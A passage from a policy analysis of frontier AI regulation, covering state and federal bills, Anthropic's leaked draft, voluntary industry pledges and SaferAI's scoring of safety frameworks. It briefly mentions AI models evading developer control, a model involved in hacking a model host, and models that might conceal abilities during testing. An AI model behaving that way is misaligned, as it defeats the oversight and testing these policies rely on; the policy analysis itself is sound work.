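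California had based SB 53 on what companies did, and New York then amended its own law to largely match SB 53. One difference is the deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). New York has already opened registration for large developers.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies the audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York. California's legislature had considered yearly audits but rejected them as recently as September 2025.

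### What an auditor measures when the developer wrote the standard

The audit clause that California dropped would have required auditors to compare a developer's conduct with its own safety plan. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require the same kind of audit every year. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any important departures from it, and assess whether the managers responsible had enough authority.

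Suppose one developer promises ten safety checks and carries out nine, while another promises three and carries out all three. An auditor who compares each company with its own framework will report a failure only at the first, although it did three times as many checks. If customers and journalists read only the audit results, the first company will have a reason to promise fewer checks.

Such audits are still useful because an auditor with access to internal records can check things outsiders can't, such as whether a company ran the tests it describes or whether a manager overruled the safety staff. This makes it harder for a company to break its promises unnoticed, but it doesn't make those promises any more demanding.

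An auditor needs an outside measure to judge whether the framework itself is good enough, such as the practice of other developers, a standard written by an independent body, or an estimate of risk. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would use risk for the biggest companies. It would create a second kind of check, in which licensed "independent verification organisations" judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

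This definition doesn't depend on what other developers do, but it can be permissive. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes, even if a further safeguard could halve the risk at little cost. The definition allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. It also adds up everyone's gains and losses, although the people harmed in a catastrophe may not be the ones who benefit from the model.

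Current practice would still influence the process. Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find them adequate before granting a licence. The Under Secretary would take existing best practices into account when setting minimum requirements for the assessments. Verifiers will probably start from the tests that developers already use, because few others exist. But they would have to explain how those tests bear on the risk, which a compliance auditor never has to do.

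### The FRONTIER Act's other requirements

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the bill. Much of it comes from SB 53, including the compute threshold, the size of harm that counts as a catastrophe, and most of the subjects a framework must cover. Unlike SB 53, it would have the Under Secretary write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, so a public official could decide that a company's framework was too thin.

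The bill has two tiers of large companies. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, needs a framework and a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed verifier. The bill would cover a company with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years, although California would not treat it as a large developer.

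The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to state what it will change, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough. The bill sets no direct fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrections become mandatory. Companies that break the transparency rules, including the duty to follow their own frameworks, face fines of up to $1 million a day. A 90-day breach could therefore cost $90 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

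The bill also restores some of what California gave up. Developers would have to report any theft of model weights or loss of control over a model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas SB 53 has no equivalent to SB 1047's ban. An emergency order could take effect at once and last up to 45 days, while a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

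King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that this structure can adapt, because verifiers judge whether each framework is adequate and Congress doesn't have to write technical standards into law. The bill is less flexible about which companies it covers. The Under Secretary may raise its thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but may not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to them.

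### The draft that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The draft too relies on outside evaluators, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

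| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations that Commerce licenses after approving their methods | Organisations that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Federal standards | Commerce sets minimum requirements and updates them | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe |
| Stopping a model | Commerce issues an order, which courts can review | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
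| State frontier AI laws | Displaced | Displaced, and states also can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's draft would let developers choose and pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act doesn't fully solve this problem, since it would also let developers choose their verifiers. But a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, which would give it a reason not to be too lenient.

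Critics objected most strongly to the process for stopping a model. The court could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of the same size as in SB 53, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. It would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

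There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a government could use an emergency power to punish a company it disliked. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could lose the use of a model for weeks before any ordinary court review. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. But the power applies only to imminent dangers, where waiting for a judge does the most harm.

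The draft also covers companies' security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research, and Hashim considers these provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's. The draft is therefore more than a list of what Anthropic already does. But its central parts fit the theory that leading companies back rules they can easily meet, because a developer could choose a self-certified evaluator and no official could later raise the standard.

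### Whether federal law would displace stronger state law

Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. This matters for anchoring because it can turn a minimum into a maximum. If federal law requires four safety measures and preempts state law, a state cannot require a fifth, as it otherwise could. If those four measures came from existing practice, states can no longer push companies beyond that practice.

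The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Hashim expects this to displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. A state might argue that its older law survives because the obligations in it aren't "new", but the bill bars enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests otherwise. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how people use AI, and apply general laws that don't single out developers. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports and sue companies under the federal act.

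Obernolte and Trahan's earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, limited its preemption clause to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned at the time that the clause could reach all three state frontier laws. The preemption clause in the bill that followed in July has no end date. A time limit would have forced Congress to reconsider whether the federal standard was still high enough.

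Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want one set of federal rules to replace what Representative Scott Peters called a "fifty-state" patchwork (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). On paper, companies would exchange lighter state duties for heavier federal ones, since no state requires anything like the licensed verifiers. The exchange is worthwhile only if the federal standard is kept up to date. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise the standard or leave it weak, while under Anthropic's draft only Congress could raise it. Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI argued that a law displacing many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve.

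### Where the proposals stand and how Anthropic replied

The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Anthropic at first defended its draft. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies" from the Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals the company had promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed within days to revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address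 some other criticisms.

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own principles for legislation. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. On 7 December he said that Anthropic's staff had turned the company's framework into legislative text because some congressional offices had asked for it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he acknowledged mistakes and said the team had gone beyond its task and he hadn't read the text.

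## Voluntary pledges to governments and how far companies kept them

Leading AI developers have also made voluntary pledges to governments, at the White House in July 2023, the Seoul summit in May 2024, the White House again in September 2026, and Paris in November 2026. None of these pledges carries a fine. If the economic theory is right, companies should readily sign pledges that describe what they already do and fall short where a pledge requires something costly.

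### What the 2023 commitments added to existing practice

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, followed by Apple in July 2024. The White House called the pledge only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended it to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The table compares the commitments with what companies had done or published before July 2023.

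| Commitment | Practice before July 2023 | What the pledge added |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Anthropic published a study of almost 39,000 such attempts in 2022. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release, according to OpenAI's report of March 2023. | Tests for every major release in scope, covering a set list of risks |
| Information sharing | Companies met in general bodies such as the Partnership on AI. | A forum for shared standards on frontier safety |
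| Weight security | Companies kept their best models' weights secret, but Meta's Llama leaked in March 2023. | Access only for staff who need it, and a programme to detect insider threats |
| Outside reports of flaws | OpenAI began paying outsiders for reports of security flaws in April 2023, but excluded harmful model outputs. | Rewards for reporting weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or the inclusion of AI systems in an existing scheme |
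| Marking AI content | Microsoft and Adobe helped found a standards group for labelling the origin of content in 2021. | Robust marks on audio and images, and tools to detect them |
| Public reporting | Google researchers had proposed standard "model cards" by 2019, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4. | A report for every significant release in scope |
| Research on societal risks | Several of the companies had published research on bias and privacy for years. | Very little |
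| Help with society's greatest challenges | Google DeepMind released its protein-structure model AlphaFold in 2021. | Very little |

The last two commitments in the table required almost nothing new from the leading companies. Red-teaming was also established at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the pledge mainly made it routine. The commitments on weight security and outside reports went further, but their wording lets a company meet them with measures it already has. Its insider-threat programme must be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property", so a company that guards its trade secrets poorly may do the same with its weights. A company can satisfy the commitment on outside reports by including its AI systems in an existing reward scheme, which OpenAI had done three months before the pledge.

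Companies did carry out some of the pledge's new commitments. Within a week of signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. In October 2023 Google extended its reward scheme to attacks specific to generative AI and said this was a way of carrying out the pledge. This is the clearest sign that the pledge had an effect, although it rests on Google's own account. Google's image watermark, released in August 2023, is weaker evidence because the company had already said in May that it was building watermarking into its models.

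### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the pledge. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the pledge's wording, and scores all 16 signatories on evidence up to the end of 2024. The four indicators for the commitment on societal risks, for example, are whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point only if evidence it had published itself, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it met the indicator.

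Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, but this is weaker agreement than it sounds because two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The whole team discussed the other 117. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's ambiguous wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The next table separates the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) from the other ten.

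| Commitment | All 16 | Six Forum members | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI content | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Weight security | 17% | 44% | 0% |

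The paper gives inconsistent scores for model weight security. Its abstract reports an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, including the data company Palantir. Its detailed tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. With either average, this commitment has the weakest public record.

The 92% score for marking AI content is inflated because half of the companies didn't make models that produce audio or images, so they passed the four indicators automatically. Without those 32 passes, the overall average falls from 53% to 50%.

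The red-teaming scores are better evidence about anchoring. Leading developers were already red-teaming their models in July 2023, so the companies behind them had to change the most to meet this commitment. By the end of 2024 the ten companies outside the Forum had published evidence for only a sixth of the red-teaming indicators, so the pledge had apparently not brought them up to the leaders' level. However, some of the ten largely don't develop models, and Wang and colleagues argue that the government should have written different commitments for companies in different positions.

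The scoring was fairly lenient. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. However, the researchers rejected some of the companies' claims. Meta counted publishing its models' capabilities and limitations as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who report security flaws without specifying that the scheme covered AI systems.

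### Why a low score may not mean a broken promise

A zero can mean that a company didn't do what it promised, that it did but published nothing about it, or that the researchers didn't find what it published. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. If all 16 companies kept their promise to limit access to their weights but only four mentioned it in public, the score for that indicator would be 25%.

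Secrecy is easiest to defend for weight security, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Wang and colleagues point to a page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Such a page gives outsiders something to check, though it doesn't prove that the actions are sufficient.

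Scores can also be too high, because a company earns the point for publishing a description of its security programme whether or not the programme works.

### The missing baseline

Even a perfect record of what companies were doing at the end of 2024 wouldn't show what the pledge changed, because that depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose one company meets 25 indicators and would have met 24 anyway, while another meets 11 and would have met 5. The first company scores much higher, but the pledge added only one indicator there and six at the second.

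Researchers could begin to build a baseline by scoring documents from before July 2023 on the same 30 indicators. A before-and-after comparison would still count improvements that would have happened anyway as effects of the pledge, so they would also need to score developers that never signed, such as Mistral. If signatories' scores had risen from 30% to 53% while the others' rose from 20% to 35%, the pledge's estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 8 percentage points. The estimate would be accurate only if both groups would have improved equally without the pledge, which is doubtful because companies chose whether to sign.

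The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. This fits the comparison with earlier documents and would mean that the higher scores mostly reflect which companies signed first rather than the effects of signing.

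The effect of signing early is also hard to separate from the effect of belonging to the Forum, because all six Forum members were among the first seven signatories. Inflection, the other early signatory, signed in July 2023 and scored 37%, below the average of the later group. It is a poor test, though, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in early 2024. Most Forum members also earned one of the information-sharing points just for belonging, which accounts for a little of their lead.

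### Whether the Seoul pledge produced safety frameworks

The pledge that sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to test because it called for a specific document by a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

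| Signatory | First framework | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Eight months before the pledge |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Five months before |
| Google | 17 May 2024 | Four days before |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | Soon after |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | February 2025 | Around the deadline |
| IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None on METR's list of December 2025 | – |

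Three companies had therefore promised something they had already done. Of the other thirteen, seven published a framework by the deadline or close to it. The pledge may also have partly prompted Google's framework, since Google published it four days before the summit and probably had the summit in mind.

Six companies published frameworks in February 2025, which is good evidence that the pledge mattered, since the summit is the obvious reason for the timing. The European code, then in draft, would also have required frameworks from companies that signed it, but the legal duties behind it didn't begin until August 2025. At the least, the pledge probably brought some frameworks forward by half a year. All twelve companies on METR's list had signed the pledge, either in Seoul or later. DeepSeek and Alibaba hadn't signed it, and neither was on the list.

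Companies complied more than economic theory would have predicted. Under the pledge, most signatories had to write a framework they didn't already have, with no penalty for failing to do so, and most of them produced one. xAI published only a draft in February and finished it in August. But writing a framework takes little effort, and each company could choose its own thresholds, so the existence of a framework doesn't show how much protection it promises.

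### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses its other title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives its main terms as four "layers of controls and audits".

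| Layer | What each company must do | Practice at signing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' "capabilities and alignment", and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems" in unintended ways | All six had published safety frameworks, but hacking incidents had already occurred |
| Internal checking team | Ensure that controls are "operating as intended" and that staff fix any problems | California already required large developers to describe such arrangements |
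| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether controls are "operating as intended" | Outside testing of models was common at some companies, but audits of their controls were not |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | OpenAI had had one since 2024 |

The promise about hacking goes beyond what companies were achieving. One of OpenAI's models had recently been involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that breach started the latest push for safety, but the accord doesn't specify which controls would prevent another one.

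The outside audit is probably the largest change in procedure. Four of the six signatories had also signed the safety chapter of the European code, which requires outside evaluation of many models, but testing a model is different from checking whether a company's controls work. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, so the accord could bring such audits forward by more than a year, but its reported terms set no date for the first one and don't require companies to publish the results. The phrase "operating as intended" also makes each company's intentions the standard, much as an audit against a company's own framework does.

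Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented it as a start and not "the only thing we will ever do". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, judged the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

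Critics thought it left the companies in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

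The accord only partly fits the theory that companies make promises to avoid stricter laws. In 2023 the White House said it would pursue legislation. In September 2026 Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so the threat of federal regulation was weaker, although states were still passing laws. The recent incidents and developers' own calls to slow down are at least as plausible a cause of the accord. The signatories accepted that eventually "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

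### The Paris Call of November 2026

Six weeks later, governments and companies signed a declaration at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

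The Paris Call ties a commitment to what developers already do more openly than any other pledge. Developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". An earlier phrase in the same sentence limits this to cases where evaluation is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A developer that has never used outside evaluators could argue that doing without them is its existing practice. The clause may have had an innocent purpose, such as protecting some developers' existing agreements with government testers, but a drafter with only that aim could have named those agreements.

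Other terms require more. Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down models "within their control", even during training and internal use. California dropped a similar duty when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. A company can presumably already switch off a model that runs on its own computers, so the new requirement is to be ready to do so before release. The words "within their control" exclude copies that other people have downloaded.

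The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This goes beyond current practice, since companies report their tests in ways that are hard to compare. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This promise could become demanding, but it requires nothing where no authority has established or recognised such a standard.

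The wording on incidents is much softer. The signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government that explored the idea and rejected it would still fully satisfy this wording.

Macron said everyone at the meeting had made commitments on independent evaluation, shared alerts and developers' responsibility. LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports the declaration. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. It also sets no deadlines, which makes it much harder to test than the Seoul pledge. Outsiders will be able to see whether the repository exists, but not whether a company failed to use an evaluator when doing so would have been "appropriate".

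### The proposed industry standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a more permanent arrangement, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July 2026 essay. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that the companies were still in talks in mid-September. The Joint Commitment, signed two weeks later, commits companies to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, but its reported terms don't create a testing body.

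Hassabis's template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the authority can fine or expel them. An AI body with voluntary membership would lack that power, because a developer that disliked a test result could leave and release its model anyway. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems that tests find.

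The companies would also have to agree on what counts as passing. If each member can block a stricter test, the body will probably settle on tests that every member's current model already passes. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) instead proposes requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release. Governments could build on the standards and practices emerging in industry but would keep authority over the requirements. A government could therefore use the companies' tests but set a pass mark that some of their models fail.

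## Company safety frameworks scored against their peers and against other industries

Most signatories of the Seoul pledge published a safety framework. In a study by SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria to measure how much they promise, and gave reasons for each score. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

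### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The criteria adapt practices from high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: how a company works out which dangers its models could pose, including ones nobody has named yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model needs stronger safeguards.
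- Risk treatment: its security, its safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and its monitoring.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can object and who checks.

A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored everything else, and two colleagues then checked the scores for consistency.

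Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored well above the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The median score was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last.

### Computing the peer ceiling

To find the peer ceiling, Stelling and colleagues take the highest score any company earned on each criterion and combine these scores using the same weights. For oversight, one part of governance, this means giving equal weight to the highest score on each of its two criteria.

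| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee that oversees risk decisions | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Governing body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Oversight score | 50% | 45% | 82.5% |

OpenAI has a board committee that can review safety decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic sends its safety reports to a trust outside its board. A company with both arrangements would score 82.5%, but no company scores above 50%.

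Across all 65 criteria, the same procedure gives 54%, three times the median. The paper's abstract gives 51%, which matches the average calculated with OpenAI's own risk analysis score of 28% instead of the 39% ceiling in the detailed results.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
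| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is largest in governance because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. Banks, nuclear operators and airlines have long had board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, but most AI developers haven't adopted them. Developers have less to copy in risk analysis, where they may need methods that nobody has invented. The scores for safeguards fit this explanation. The ceiling is 74% for information security, where developers can use established methods, and 40% for safeguards against misuse.

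The explanation fits Microsoft and Amazon less well. Both have established corporate governance, yet they score only 25% and 21% on this dimension. They may not have extended it to AI, or they may have done so without describing it in their frameworks. If many companies have left such arrangements out of their frameworks, part of the governance gap reflects incomplete documentation.

### What each standard would ask of a developer

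The table shows four levels at which a regulator could set a standard and how many percentage points companies' scores would have to rise to meet each one.

| Standard | Level | Typical developer (18%) | Anthropic (34%) | All twelve together | Companies that must improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 18% | 0 | 0 | 29 | 5 |
| Best single company | 34% | 16 | 0 | 179 | 11 |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 36 | 20 | 419 | 12 |
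| Full benchmark from other industries | 100% | 82 | 66 | 971 | 12 |

Amazon scores 18%, which is typical. It has the most detailed security section of the twelve, but no fixed schedule for testing its models, no board committee on risk and no internal audit of its AI safeguards. It could catch up with Anthropic by adding a testing schedule and a risk officer. To reach the peer ceiling, it would also need a board committee like OpenAI's, a management risk committee like G42's and internal audits like Microsoft's.

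The full benchmark includes commitments that no company makes. One is a numerical risk tolerance, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Another is a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, on which all twelve companies score zero. None scores above 10% on looking for previously unknown risks before release. Amazon could gain 36 of the 82 points it lacks by copying other companies, but it has no peer to copy for the remaining 46.

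A regulator would also have to decide whether to require a total score or particular provisions. OpenAI's total is only one point below Anthropic's, so OpenAI would have to change almost nothing to meet a required total of 34%. It would have to change much more to match everything in Anthropic's framework, since it scores 0% on having a risk officer and on testing at set intervals, where Anthropic scores 75% and 100%. A required total lets each developer earn whichever points are easiest, even if the measures that earn them do little about the greatest danger.

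More than half of the companies score 0% on having a risk officer, on having a management risk committee and on internal audit. A regulator who set the standard for each criterion at the median score would therefore require none of the three.

Points don't measure effort or safety, either. A company can gain some points by adding a paragraph to its framework, while others require years of research. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap to the peer ceiling could make AI substantially safer if better frameworks reduce risk.

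### Could one company adopt every best practice?

A provision in one company's framework is good evidence that a company can promise it, but weaker evidence that a single company could carry out all the best provisions at once. Stelling and colleagues leave open whether practices that work at one developer would work at another.

Most of the governance provisions look compatible with each other. A company with a board committee can still hire outside auditors or appoint a risk officer. But a founder who controls a company would have to give up some of that control to create a body like Anthropic's trust. Adding bodies can also blur responsibility, because a manager, a committee, the board and an outside trust may each expect another to stop a dangerous release. The scoring doesn't account for this. A company with a perfect board committee and no outside body can score at most 50% for oversight,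 although some experts might reasonably prefer one strong committee to two weaker bodies.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five frontier developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Cohere, last overall, scores highest on ranking risks by likelihood and severity. These companies may have good ideas, but Stelling and colleagues point out that they may also face less pressure to implement what they write. If only the five frontier developers count, the peer ceiling falls by about six points, to roughly 48%. That is still more than two and a half times the median, so commitments from less advanced developers account for little of the gap between the ceiling and the median.

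SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The paper discloses this, and it hardly affects the result, since the ceiling would be about 52% without G42. The ceiling is also biased upward because it takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion. If graders are slightly too generous to one company and slightly too harsh on another, only the generous score counts. Such errors probably explain some of the gap between 18% and 54%.

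### Promises, weights and borrowed practices

Like the scores for the White House pledge, these are based on published documents and can be too high or too low. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues defend low scores for companies that publish little, because the scoring criteria cover things a developer should disclose. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. California can now fine large developers for violating their frameworks. The scores are a fair test of documents that regulators and the public are supposed to rely on, but they don't show which company's models are safest.

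Researchers need more than a company's published policy to check its conduct. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents that the four companies used internally.

The study scores companies' documents mostly on whether a commitment is present and how detailed it is. A company can earn a high score for defining capability thresholds even if they are set too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising a yearly audit even if the auditor it chooses lacks expertise or independence.

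The weights are judgements too, and which company ranks first depends on them. Anthropic leads OpenAI because of its higher governance score, 49% against 35%. OpenAI would lead if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. The main finding depends less on the weights. Without governance, the peer ceiling would be 47%, still almost three times the median of 16%.

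Individual scores are less stable than totals. A table on SaferAI's criteria, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July, gave Anthropic 25% for naming risk owners and 75% for its procedures after incidents. The later study gives it 50% for each, but Anthropic's governance total rose only from 48% to 49%. Stelling and colleagues report that only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the analysis, so the graders probably read the same Anthropic framework differently.

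It is less clear whether the benchmark suits AI. SaferAI didn't score an airline or a nuclear operator, so a score of 100% represents principles drawn from those industries, not a level anyone has measured there. The paper calls the benchmark aspirational. Older industries also learned much of what they know from decades of accidents. AI developers have few comparable records for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and an AI model, unlike a reactor, might conceal its abilities during a test.

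These differences weaken the case for copying particular methods, especially numerical risk estimates, but not the case for independent auditors or for managers who can object to a release, because commercial pressure can distort decisions in any industry. If an AI accident could be irreversible, developers have less room to learn by trial and error than airlines had.

### Grading the same companies on another scale

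The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It covers far more than frameworks, including model safety tests, past incidents and whistleblower protection. Seven experts award letter grades against absolute standards, and each decides how to weight the indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

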